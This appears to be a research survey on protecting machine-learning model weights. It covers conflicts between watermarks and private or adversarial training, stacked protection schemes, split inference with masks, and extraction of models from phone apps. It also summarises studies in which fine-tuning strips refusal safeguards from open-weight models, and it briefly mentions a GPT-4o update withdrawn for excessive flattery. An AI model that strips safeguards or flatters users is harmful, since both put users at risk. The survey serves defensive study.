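Szyller and Asokan first tried to resolve the conflicts by weakening one of the mechanisms. Looser privacy settings still left watermark accuracy below 0.5. Milder adversarial training removed the conflict on FashionMNIST but made protection against altered images much weaker. Increasing the share of radioactive images from 10 percent to 20 or 35 percent left the signal near zero and made the model less accurate.

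They then trained the model privately on the main data and used a separate optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, for ordinary training on the watermark images. This restored watermark accuracy to 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on FashionMNIST, but accuracy on CIFAR10 reached only 0.67, which they still counted as a conflict. The repair also weakens the formal privacy guarantee, which assumes that every update to the weights is private. That may not matter much in practice, since the watermark images contain nothing secret. The same approach did little for either conflict with adversarial training.

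Szyller and Asokan also point out that the people who add conflicting protections may not know about each other. A company might buy radioactive data from one supplier, use a training service that adds a watermark, and ask for adversarial training. Unless the suppliers disclose what they have done, nobody has a reason to test the combination.

### Predicting which protections will conflict

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) later looked for a general explanation in *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect other risks. They proposed that these effects come from overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and from memorisation of individual examples. Adversarial training, for instance, can make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Their account also fits the watermark result, since watermarks work better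 in models with more capacity to memorise, while private training works better in models with less. They used it to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments supported both predictions. Many of the other combinations in their survey remained unexplored.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) gives two reasons why a pair of defences can conflict. The later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. Backdoor watermarks are vulnerable for the first reason, because they work the same way as an attacker's hidden trigger and a method for removing triggers can remove them too. On FashionMNIST, fine-tuning to remove planted triggers cut watermark accuracy from 99.9 to 10.2 percent. The experiment used a small white square for both the attacker's trigger and the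 owner's watermark, which made this outcome especially likely.

Duddu and colleagues turned the two reasons into a short checklist that predicts, without any training runs, whether a pair of schemes will work together. They report 90 percent accuracy on eight pairs from earlier studies, where the figure is the average of the checklist's accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs. However, they had drawn on that literature to develop the checklist, so their 30 new pairs are a better test. On those, the checklist scored 81 percent, rising to 86 percent after they adjusted some settings. It recognised every compatible pair but initially missed three of the eight conflicts.

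One of those misses involved dataset inference, which had worked well alongside both of Szyller and Asokan's training methods. It stopped working after a model was trained to treat demographic groups more equally, and none of the 36 alternative settings fixed it.

Other combinations were more successful. When the researchers used one watermark in the data and another in the model, both remained almost perfectly detectable. They also found that all five of the three-defence combinations they tried could work. In earlier research they cite, a watermark survived adversarial training because its designers had used larger image changes than the training did. A conflict between two particular methods therefore doesn't show that every watermark conflicts with every form of adversarial training.

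*Amulet* (2025) introduced a software library for measuring these interactions, and noted that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind them was still missing.

### Tests on language models

The image classifiers in these experiments were much smaller than the models that developers now want to protect. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They applied six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, in pairs, one after the other, with each pair combining two different aims. Testing every pair in both orders on all six models gave 144 combinations.

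They measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

Relative regression = (increase in the first risk after the second defence) / (reduction achieved by the first defence)

A value of 0 means that the first defence kept its full effect, and 1 means that the model returned to its original level of risk. Negative values mean that the second defence reduced the first risk further. Meng and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but increased the first risk.

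They found 57 conflicts. Some were very small, and some of these may be due to chance because each combination was trained only once. In 31 of the 57, the model lost more than a tenth of the earlier benefit, and in ten it lost more than half. The most consistent pattern involved CAT, a form of adversarial training. When applied after either fairness defence, it reversed 19 to 72 percent of the fairness gain on all six models.

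Other results depended heavily on the order and the model. On the smaller Llama model, a method for making the model forget private information reversed 31 percent of the gain from earlier safety training. When the safety training came second, it slightly improved the privacy protection. A different forgetting method reversed 70 percent of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but improved safety on the larger one. A developer therefore can't safely assume that two methods that worked together on one model will work together on another.

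To find out why, Meng and colleagues examined the models' internal activity in 11 cases. In all eight where the first protection weakened, the second round of training changed that activity in the opposite direction from the first, while in the other three both rounds changed it in the same direction. They then added a penalty for opposing changes and retrained six of the conflicting combinations. The earlier losses disappeared, and the second defence kept at least 96.9 percent of its benefit. Six selected cases are too few to show that the penalty works generally, but it did better in them than most of the repairs that Szyller and Asokan tried.

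*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) studied a related problem, in which a single defence worsens a risk it wasn't designed to address. It covered 32 defended language models, including 14 that the original researchers had released publicly. In four cases where another risk had increased, the study compared the defended model with one fine-tuned on ordinary maths problems, to check whether any similar training would have had the same effect. These tests can help someone choose one defence, but they don't show what happens when a developer adds a second.

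### Which pairs conflict, coexist or remain untested

| Pair | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark and private training | Conflict, repaired on two of three datasets | Small image classifiers |
| Backdoor watermark and adversarial training | Conflict on two of three datasets | Small image classifiers |
| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Conflict | Small image classifiers |
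| Backdoor watermark and trigger removal | Conflict | Small image classifiers |
| Radioactive data and private training | Coexist, with a weaker signal | Small image classifiers |
| Dataset inference and private or adversarial training | Coexist, but with a risk of false accusations | Small image classifiers |
| Data watermark and model watermark | Coexist | Small image classifiers |
| Safety, privacy and fairness training | Varies with the pair, order and model | Language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters |
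| File encryption and a weight transformation | Should coexist until decryption | No test in these studies |
| Two weight transformations | Formats usually incompatible | No test in these studies |

Most of the measured conflicts are between protections with different aims, such as proving ownership and preserving privacy. But a developer who wants a backup in case one scheme is broken needs two protections with the same aim. Duddu and colleagues began with 55 possible pairs and removed seven because both protections had the same aim, including every pair of model watermarks. None of the studies combined two methods of hiding weights.

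We can't learn much about those methods from the training results either. TaylorMLP, file encryption and trusted hardware all leave the original training unchanged, so adding one can't erase another through training. For two schemes that hide weights, the incompatible formats and multiplied overheads are the evidence for Yang and colleagues' remark.

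## Would a second scheme reduce the risk if one is broken?

A second scheme may help little, even if the developer can deal with the incompatible formats and the slowdowns. The benefit depends on how the developer uses the two schemes and whether one attack can defeat both. Some arrangements make theft more likely.

### Three ways to use two schemes

Let P(A) be the probability that somebody breaks scheme A while the model is still valuable, P(B) the same for scheme B, and P(A and B) the probability that both break.

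If a developer protects the same copy with two schemes, A and B, an attacker has to break both to get the weights. The probability of losing the weights is therefore P(A and B), the probability that both schemes are broken.

The developer could instead issue the same model in two versions, giving some customers a copy protected by A and others a copy protected by B. This looks like spreading the risk, but both versions contain the same weights, and an attacker can pick whichever scheme is weaker. The developer loses the weights with probability

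P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where the last term corrects for counting the case in which both schemes break twice.

A developer with several models could also protect some with one scheme and the rest with another, for example five with A and five with B.

The table shows what happens if each scheme has a 0.3 chance of breaking. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these probabilities for real schemes.

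| Chance that both schemes break | Stacked: weights exposed | Two versions: weights exposed | Ten models, split evenly: average number exposed | Ten models, split evenly: all exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (independent) | 0.09 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 (always break together) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 |

With a single scheme, the chance of losing the weights would be 0.30. Issuing two versions is therefore worse than issuing one, unless the schemes always break together. After one scheme is broken, a second version lets the developer keep serving customers in a format that still works, but the weights have already leaked.

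The formula may even understate the danger of two versions, because it assumes that an attacker tackles each scheme separately, when an attacker can also compare the versions. The attack by Zhou and colleagues compares versions from devices that regularly change how they disguise the weights. The changes are meant to limit what an attacker can learn about any one disguise, but each change supplies another version of the same weights. With four versions, the attack can separate the weights from one common type of mask. Yang and colleagues suggest a stricter security game in which the attacker can ask for many releases, although they needed only one to break TaylorMLP.

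Splitting ten models between two schemes keeps the average number exposed at three, however closely related the schemes are. It makes losing all ten less likely, but it raises the chance of losing at least five from 0.30 to 0.51 if the schemes are independent. This could suit a company that would survive losing half its models but not all of them. It helps less if the models are all fine-tuned from one secret base model, because five stolen models would reveal a lot about the other five. If the second scheme is weaker than the first, moving models to it increases the average loss.

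### How cryptographers combine schemes

Stacking gives the best numbers in the table, and cryptographers have studied how to do it reliably. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives*, by Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, defines a (1,2)-robust combiner as a construction that turns two candidate schemes into one that stays secure even if one candidate fails. A (k,n)-robust combiner takes n candidates and needs at least k of them to be secure.

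A simple combiner for a secret key uses XOR, which takes two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. Suppose the key is 1011. The sender picks four random bits, say 0110, and XORs them with the key to get 1101. The sender encrypts 0110 with scheme A and 1101 with scheme B. The recipient decrypts both and XORs them to recover 1011.

An attacker who breaks only A learns 0110, which came from four coin tosses and is unrelated to the key. An attacker who breaks only B learns 1101, but all 16 possible keys remain equally likely without the coin tosses. The same reasoning applies to real keys, which are much longer. The recipient needs both schemes to decrypt correctly, so this combiner doesn't help if one of them loses data.

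Encrypting a message twice, with one scheme inside the other, protects against some attackers but not others when one scheme is broken. According to *Folklore practice and theory of robust combiners*, double encryption is a robust combiner against an attacker who can have messages of their choice encrypted, but not against one who, after seeing the target ciphertext, can get any other ciphertext decrypted. If the outer scheme is broken, the second attacker can strip off the outer layer, add a new one, and submit the result as a different ciphertext. Decrypting it gives them the original message, even though the inner scheme is still secure.

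*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes a similar approach called hybrid algorithms. In an early example, TLS 1.0, a protocol for securing internet connections, combined the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. Today the main purpose is to prepare for quantum computers. Two computers can agree on a key by combining the output of a traditional method, such as elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, with that of ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist quantum attacks. The traditional method has been tested for decades, and the newer one should still protect the key if quantum computers break the traditional one.

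Hybrids depend on at least one component staying strong. Barker and colleagues warn that they also make protocols more complex, that their security can be harder to analyse than either component's alone, and that users may face a second transition when the traditional part is no longer allowed. They still consider hybrids a good strategy while the newer algorithms are uncertain. A model developer could use a hybrid to deliver the decryption key for an encrypted model file, which would protect the key in transit but not after it reaches the customer.

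Some cryptographic tools are much harder to combine. In oblivious transfer, a receiver gets one of two messages and the sender doesn't find out which. *Robuster Combiners for Oblivious Transfer* reports that Harnik and colleagues found a combiner that works if two of three candidates are secure, but proved that combiners of a certain type can't work if only one of two candidates is secure. Oblivious transfer is a standard part of protocols that let two parties compute on data they hide from each other, including protocols for running a model without revealing its weights.

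### Why weights are harder to split than keys

The XOR combiner protects a secret only until someone uses the secret. A developer could split a model's weights the same way, but the customer's machine would have to reassemble them to run the model, and the customer could then copy the weights. A combiner for a working model needs each part to hide its share of the weights even while computing with it.

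Splitting by addition seems more promising. The developer writes a weight matrix W as W₁ + W₂, where W₁ is random, and the layer's main computation splits neatly:

Wx = W₁x + W₂x

If the developer then released W₁ under scheme A and W₂ under scheme B, and the customer ran both and added the results, the customer could solve for W₁ and W₂ without breaking either scheme, because they would see the inputs and outputs of each part. A TaylorMLP user can solve for weights in the same way.

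The activation function can't be moved inside the two parts to hide their outputs. With ReLU, for example, partial results of 3 and −2 should give ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but applying ReLU to each part first turns the −2 into 0 and gives 3 + 0 = 3. A component that the customer can't look inside therefore has to add the partial results before applying the activation function.

In theory, combiners avoid this. *Robust Combiners and Universal Constructions for Quantum Cryptography* (2023) notes that they exist for functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn only the result of one particular computation on encrypted data. Cryptographers have designed combiners for obfuscation too. But a combiner has to run the schemes it combines, and obfuscation is already far too slow for a language model.

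### Splitting a model with SLIP

The nearest practical approach is to give part of each computation to a trusted party, such as a cloud server or a protected area of a chip. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides a weight matrix W into a small secret part, W_C, and a large exposed part, W_D. The trusted party keeps W_C, and the customer's ordinary hardware gets W_D and does most of the computation.

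The scheme chooses the parts using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ranked by size, and the trusted party keeps the largest few. It has to keep at least two because the components are at right angles to one another, so an attacker who has all but one can work out the direction of the last. In tests on Llama-2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, removing fewer than ten components from some types of layer in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands.

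The trusted party also has to hide the layer's input from the customer's hardware, which it does with random masks. Suppose W is the single number 13, split into W_C = 10 and W_D = 3, and the input a is 5. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts.

| Step | Who does it | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a random mask r and compute its effect c | Trusted party, in advance | r = 60, c = 3 × 60 = 180, or 79 |
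| Mask the input | Trusted party | 5 + 60 = 65 |
| Multiply by W_D | Customer's hardware | 3 × 65 = 195, or 94 |
| Remove the mask's effect | Trusted party | 94 − 79 = 15 |
| Add the secret part's result | Trusted party | 15 + 10 × 5 = 65 |

The result is 13 × 5, as it should be. The customer's hardware receives only 65 as its input, and because the mask was random, any other number was equally likely.

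*SLIP-SEC* proves that, with fresh masks, the exchange reveals nothing about the secret part beyond what the model's inputs and outputs reveal. It also adds a check against hardware that returns wrong answers. The trusted party prepares k random tests for each layer, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer anywhere in a model with L layers is at most L/pᵏ, where p is the modulus. With 32 layers, a modulus of about two billion and one test per layer, that chance is below one in 60 million.

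Both proofs assume that the split is safe, meaning that an attacker who has W_D can't build a better copy than they could from the model's answers alone. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every large language model has a safe split. To test this, they fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2 on a public dataset. The attack failed to restore the model when 92 to 97.5 percent of it was exposed, but restoration became easier as they exposed more. This evidence is limited because their definition also lets the attacker query the full model, and training on its answers could work better than training on public data. If the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker could also try filling in the missing components from the public model.

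SLIP exposes W_D by design and relies entirely on the trusted party to protect the rest of the weights, so an attacker who breaks into the trusted party gets all of them. SLIP is therefore not a robust combiner. A robust combiner would need two separately protected parties, neither of which could reveal the weights alone, and the protocol between them would have much higher overhead.

### The cost of fresh masks

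To compute a mask's effect, the trusted party has to do the same multiplication by W_D that the scheme is meant to offload. If the trusted party uses each mask only once, it does as much of this work in advance as it avoids later.

Designers are therefore tempted to reuse masks. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured how much time this saves on Llama-3-8B with a trusted execution environment as the trusted party. With fresh masks, a user waited 187 seconds for the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt. The wait fell to 3.61 seconds when the trusted environment made each mask by mixing ten stored ones in random proportions.

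The shortcut is insecure because every mix of ten stored masks lies in the same ten-dimensional space, which an attacker can describe completely after seeing ten suitable examples. Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard, a scheme that shuffles the weights, with stored masks added. They sent inputs of all zeros, which returned only the masks, and used the results to build a filter that cancels any future mask. Then they sent inputs with a single 1 and tracked where it ended up, which revealed the secret shuffle. For Llama-3-8B this took about six minutes per layer, and storing more masks made the attack slower but didn't prevent it. The rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18.

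Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that use this general masking pattern, but did not attack it. Their attack wouldn't work on SLIP with fresh masks. However, Refael and colleagues' speed estimate for SLIP includes mixing 50 sampled noise vectors at each split layer, which looks like the same shortcut.

That estimate also understates the network time. It gives 222 milliseconds for processing a 32-token input on a simplified Llama-2, including 71 milliseconds for transferring data. But 70 layers are split, and each one needs a message to the cloud and a reply. At the assumed delay of 35 milliseconds, even one delay per layer adds up to 2.45 seconds. The paper's formula also gives 18.5 million numbers to transfer, ten times the figure in its results. Sending them at the assumed speed would take another three seconds.

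Putting the trusted party on a chip in the customer's machine would avoid most of this delay. It would also help with privacy. SLIP gives the input to both parties, so if the trusted party is the developer's server, a hospital that runs SLIP sends its patient records to the developer.

### When one attack breaks both schemes

The 0.09 in the table requires two schemes that fail independently, and the best evidence on stacked disguises suggests that they don't. Zhou and colleagues found that the weight transformations in seven published schemes use only four operations: changing a few entries, adding a simple pattern across the whole matrix, shuffling the columns and rescaling the columns. Six of the schemes use just one operation. Stacking more of them doesn't create anything new, because two shuffles in a row are just another shuffle, and the same goes for the other operations. Any combination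 simplifies to

(W + S + L) D Π

where S holds the changed entries, L is the added pattern, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked individual schemes and a stack of all four operations. The figures are the average accuracy of the attacker's substitute model across ten combinations of model and task.

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The unprotected weights | 91.1% |
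| Weights protected by one published scheme | 90.3–90.6% |
| Weights protected by all four operations | 90.0% |
| No protected weights, only the public base model | 62.5% |

In every case the attacker also had up to 1 percent of the original amount of task data. Combining all four operations lowered the attacker's result by less than one percentage point, so these disguises belong near the bottom row of the hedging table, where both schemes break together. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. The attack also needs a public base model for comparison, so the result may not apply to a model that a developer trained from scratch.

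Schemes that look different can also share a cause of failure. A developer might run SLIP's trusted party inside a chip's protected area and also encrypt the model file with a key that only the same chip can use, in which case an attacker who breaks the chip defeats both schemes. The middle row of the table, with a joint probability of 0.20, would fit a pair with about an 18 percent chance of a shared failure like this. If no shared failure happens, each scheme would have a 14 percent chance of breaking on its own.

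Choosing schemes with unrelated weaknesses helps only if both are reasonably strong. If TaylorMLP is combined with trusted hardware, the probability that both are broken is close to the probability that the hardware is broken, because TaylorMLP is almost certain to be broken.

No scheme that hides weights can stop an attacker from copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Refael and colleagues state that SLIP doesn't protect against this. They say they know of no rigorous defence, only improvised ones such as limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers.

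Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody makes a good enough copy this way, whether or not the protection breaks. With one scheme that has a 30 percent chance of breaking, the developer's total risk is 37 percent. Adding a second, independent scheme with the same chance of breaking cuts the total to about 18 percent, but further schemes cannot bring it below 10 percent.

Copying a model through its outputs is harder than stealing its weights. The 62.5 percent in the table is the result an attacker got by training the public model on a small amount of task data. An attacker can improve on that by collecting more answers. A query limit works only if something outside the customer's control counts the queries, and a customer with a TaylorMLP file can generate as many answers as their own hardware allows.

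## What happens to released models when their protection is broken?

When researchers publish an attack on a protection scheme, extracting the weights from copies of the model already on customers' disks takes less skill. It takes even less once somebody turns the attack into a tool. The copies don't change and still run, and the developer may see no sign of trouble. After one person posts the recovered weights online, everyone else can download them instead of extracting them.

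### From a published attack to a download

*Taylor Unswift* introduced TaylorMLP in October 2024, and Yang and colleagues published a working attack on it eight months later, in June 2025. Nobody appears to have released a commercial model in TaylorMLP's format, so the best evidence on what happens after a protection scheme is broken comes from phone apps.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. In 41 percent of these, the developers had not encrypted the models. For the encrypted ones, the researchers wrote a deliberately simple tool that searched the phone's memory for the decrypted model while the app was running. They got the model to run in 29 apps and extracted it from 18. Many developers had licensed the same models from shared suppliers, so those 18 extractions exposed models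 in 347 apps.

One lending app's developers encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files together, and encrypted the package. The tool recovered the models anyway, because the app had to remove both layers of encryption before it could use them.

Later tools automated more of the work. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of research on such attacks, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that writes the code needed to reuse an extracted model, so its user doesn't need to understand how the app works. DeMistify succeeded for 1,250 of 1,511 apps.

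Weights recovered by breaking a protection scheme would spread in the same way as copies of Google's Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome downloads to users' computers. At least two people have posted copies on Hugging Face. *gemini nano extracted from chrome* includes a short note on loading the model. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* gives the location of the weights file on a Windows computer and instructions for running the model. Neither uploader mentions having to decrypt anything, so they probably didn't break a protection scheme.

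Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies whose Android apps had leaked models, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, and five replied. Four had shipped models without encryption. One of these hadn't known that its models could leak, another hadn't realised how much harm a leak could do, and two said they had no practical way to protect their models. The fifth company had encrypted its models and began working on stronger protection with outside security specialists. Sun and colleagues don't report any company replacing the models already on people's phones.

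### Why reissuing the same weights doesn't help

Suppose a developer has released weights W under scheme A. After somebody breaks A, the developer publishes the same W under a stronger scheme, B. Anyone who kept the old file can still use the attack on A to recover W, even if B is unbreakable.

The new version does keep W from people who never had the old file, as long as nobody gives it to them. If each of n customers independently has a probability p of keeping the old file and sharing the recovered weights, the probability that at least one does so is

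1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 percent, this is about 10 percent for 10 customers, 39 percent for 50, and 99 percent for 500. A developer with ten corporate customers might therefore gain something by asking them to delete the old file and sending them a new one, but a developer whose model is in a popular app would gain almost nothing.

Reissuing can also backfire if the old scheme is weakened but not fully broken. Suppose each version hides W by adding a different simple pattern to it. Subtracting one version from the other cancels W and leaves only the difference between the two patterns, which helps an attacker work out each pattern. Zhou and colleagues use a more elaborate form of this comparison in their attack on changing disguises.

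### Why a successor may be partly exposed

The developer could instead fine-tune the old model and release only the improved version. Its weights are W + Δ, where Δ is the change from fine-tuning. An attacker who has recovered W already has everything except Δ, which is usually small compared with W.

A successor fine-tuned from leaked weights is easier to attack. Zhou and colleagues' attack needs a public base model for comparison. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction of each column in a weight matrix, so the attacker can match disguised columns to public ones. A developer's leaked weights can serve as the base model for attacking every successor fine-tuned from them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a leaked base model, but their method should work equally well with one.

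The old weights can also help an attacker recover the successor's training data. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) studies attackers who know at least part of either the questions or the answers in a fine-tuning dataset and try to extract the other half. They can use any reasonably capable base model, but the attack works better with the one that was actually fine-tuned.

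The exposure is only partial because the old weights contain nothing that the successor learned later. If the successor's value comes from its new training data, an attacker still has to break scheme B or imitate the successor's answers. A developer who doesn't want to reuse the exposed weights can train a new model from random weights, but has to pay the full cost of training again.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

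In cryptography, "harvest now, decrypt later" means storing protected data today to open it once its protection can be broken. A customer can do this with a protected model just by keeping the file, whereas spies first have to intercept the messages they want to store.

A file protected by a weight transformation like TaylorMLP contains everything an attacker will need, so any stored copy becomes readable as soon as somebody finds an attack. An attacker with a copy of an encrypted model still needs the key, which might leak or be extracted from a compromised chip. Someone who also recorded the exchange that delivered the key might eventually be able to recover it with a quantum computer.

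The protection has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing. Let B be the time from release until an attacker can open the file, and V the time from release until nobody gains much by opening it. The developer is exposed for V − B, or not at all if B is longer than V. V can differ greatly between commercial value and potential harm, because a model that nobody would pay for may still contain dangerous information.

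The timeline below follows a general-purpose model that is among the best available when it is released. It assumes that:

- Somebody stores a copy on the first day.
- The scheme lasts eight months, as TaylorMLP did.
- Open models catch up after 12 months. This is the upper end of the 6-to-12-month gap that Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) give in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.
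- The model has some dangerous knowledge that the open models lack, and society takes five years to develop defences against its misuse. The five years are purely illustrative.

| Months after release | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Somebody stores the protected file | No immediate loss |
| 8 | Researchers publish an attack | The stored file can be opened |
| 9 | Somebody posts the recovered weights | The developer can no longer control who has them |
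| 12 | Comparable open models appear | The commercial advantage ends, four months after the break |
| 60 | Defences against misuse are in place | The potential for harm ends, 52 months after the break |

The commercial loss depends heavily on how quickly open models catch up. If they caught up in six months, the model would have lost its advantage before the break. Hossain and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models have lagged by 5 to 22 months. With a 22-month lag, the developer would lose 14 months of advantage because of the break.

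### What the developer loses

Developers protect models for several reasons, and a break can defeat some of their aims without affecting others.

| Aim | What a break allows | What the developer may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can read and copy the weights | Training data and later improvements |
| Paid access | People can use the model without paying | Customers who want support or a valid licence |
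| Limits on fine-tuning | People can retrain the model for any purpose | Legal terms that forbid this |
| Safe behaviour | People can get help with dangerous requests | Safeguards on the developer's own servers |
| Proof of origin | People can remove the identifying mark | Marks in unaltered copies and earlier outputs |

Pastuszak showed that people can get around paid access to a model even when its weights stay secret. He couldn't obtain the decryption key for an encrypted model in an iPhone app, but he took control of the running app and fed the model his own inputs. With TaylorMLP, a user who recovers the weights also gets around the speed limit and the barrier to fine-tuning.

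Sun and colleagues found that Face++, a supplier of face recognition models, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence. They also found 60 cases in which several apps shared a single licence; one licence appeared in 12 apps. Some of these cases may be legitimate, since one company can make several apps, but Sun and colleagues suspected that many were not. The licence files were often unprotected, so a thief could copy the licence instead of attacking the model.

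A stolen model can also be used against people who rely on the original. SafetyCore is a Google service for Android that detects nudity in images so that the Messages app can blur them. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted its model from a phone and used it to learn how to alter images so that the detector misjudged them. Google gives SafetyCore away, so the theft cost it no sales, but the filter became less reliable for everyone still using that version. The model file wasn't encrypted, but Guyomard and colleagues argue that someone with full control of a phone can get around encryption too.

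### Safeguards in open weights

Safeguards trained into open weights have more to withstand, because attackers have the weights from the start. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that safeguards meant to survive hostile fine-tuning are very hard to evaluate and can easily look more durable than they are. They advised researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined attackers.

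The larger 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, supports that warning. The researchers successfully tampered with all 21 models in their main test and got similar results in early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. They also applied seven published defences to three models themselves, and none reliably resisted tampering without damaging the model.

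They then repeated some tests with a much weaker attack. Tuning one defence against it reduced one model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weaker test could have published an impressive result and released the model with false confidence.

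Some defences also made models less capable. One reduced a model's worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but even before any attack it cut the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from about 0.45 to 0.18. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for its own work may damage them by accident.

The study tested only safeguards that teach a model to refuse, not the removal of dangerous material before training, which the UK AI Security Institute found more promising. Saad Hossain, who led the study, told the University of Waterloo that defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe. A developer can publish a version with better safeguards, but anyone who wants a model that complies with harmful requests can keep the old one.

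### Watermarks that users can remove

Proof of origin has a similar problem. If a separate program adds a watermark after the model has made an image, anyone who downloads the model can delete that program. Stable Signature, a watermark Meta developed for publicly downloadable image generators, is instead trained into the decoder, the part of the model that turns its internal representation into a finished picture. Every image then carries a hidden mark that a detector can read.

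Stable Signature's developers considered their watermark robust partly because their own attempt to remove it from the model made the images much worse. *Stable Signature is Unstable*, a 2024 paper by Hu, Jiang and colleagues at Duke University, describes a better attack. The researchers took a watermarked version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a popular image generator, and retrained its decoder on ordinary images without the mark. The detector no longer recognised the altered model's images, which showed little visible loss of quality. The attack also worked without the encoder, a part of the model that a developer might choose not to release.

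The break doesn't affect images already made with the original model, so a detected watermark is still useful evidence. But a missing watermark is now only weak evidence that an image didn't come from the model, because someone could have made it with an altered copy. A new watermark wouldn't change this for the old model. It might not protect a successor either, since users may be able to combine the old, altered decoder with the rest of the new model if the two are compatible.

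This kind of watermark identifies images, while others identify the model itself. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can get around model watermarks too with some effort. The institute still considers them useful, just as fingerprints are useful to the police even though criminals can wear gloves.

### What a developer can still do

The most immediate remedy is to have copies taken down. Casper and colleagues show the limits of this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and users went back to the earlier version. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Removing a popular download page makes a model harder to find, which may stop casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep using it or upload it again.

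Licence enforcement works best against companies that have something to lose. A bank, for example, is unlikely to build a product on stolen weights if the developer could sue. But the developer first has to discover the theft, and Sun and colleagues point out that a supplier using offline licences can't tell how many devices are using its model. Online licences let the supplier count devices, but a thief who has extracted the weights can run them without a licence check.

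Tracing can help a developer find the companies worth suing. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes that an app store add watermarks to the models in its apps. The store would keep the trigger queries for each watermark and try them on suspicious apps. This only requires using the app, so it works even if the thief has encrypted the stolen model. But the store has to add the watermark before the theft, and the system can't find someone who runs a stolen model privately.

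Developers can also withdraw support. Chrome checks for Gemini Nano updates when it starts, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, so Google can replace the model for ordinary users. Copies on Hugging Face don't receive those updates and will gradually become outdated. This is a weak punishment, because a thief still has a working model. If the developer also shuts down the old version, paying customers lose a product they depend on, while the recovered weights keep working.

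Releasing a better successor gives people a reason to abandon the old model. The UK AI Security Institute recommends replacing a harmful model with a safer version to make the harmful one obsolete sooner. This is probably the best remedy for commercial losses, since most customers want the best model they can get. It's less effective against misuse, because a safer successor isn't better for someone who wants dangerous help. A successor trained from scratch would also avoid the weaknesses of reusing exposed weights.

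### Does a break matter if models age quickly?

If models become obsolete within months, or if anyone can download a comparable one for free, a developer may not lose much when the protection fails. To test the first part of this argument, suppose that a model's monthly earnings halve every h months. The share of its lifetime earnings still to come after t months is then

2^(−t/h)

This is the most that a developer can lose in sales of that model if somebody breaks the protection at time t.

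| Earnings halve every | Break after 8 months | Break after 2 years | Break after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 0.4% | Almost nothing |
| 6 months | 40% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 12 months | 63% | 25% | 0.1% |

The argument is convincing for a scheme that lasts ten years, because a developer who encrypts a model today has little commercial reason to worry about someone opening the file in the 2030s. The argument is much weaker for a scheme that fails as quickly as TaylorMLP. Even if earnings halve every six months, up to 40 percent of them are still at risk after eight months.

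Some models also become outdated more slowly than general-purpose chatbots. Many of the models that Sun and colleagues extracted recognise faces or read identity cards, and a company may use the same model for years if it works well. For a filter like SafetyCore, the danger lasts as long as phones run the extracted version, even if it is outdated.

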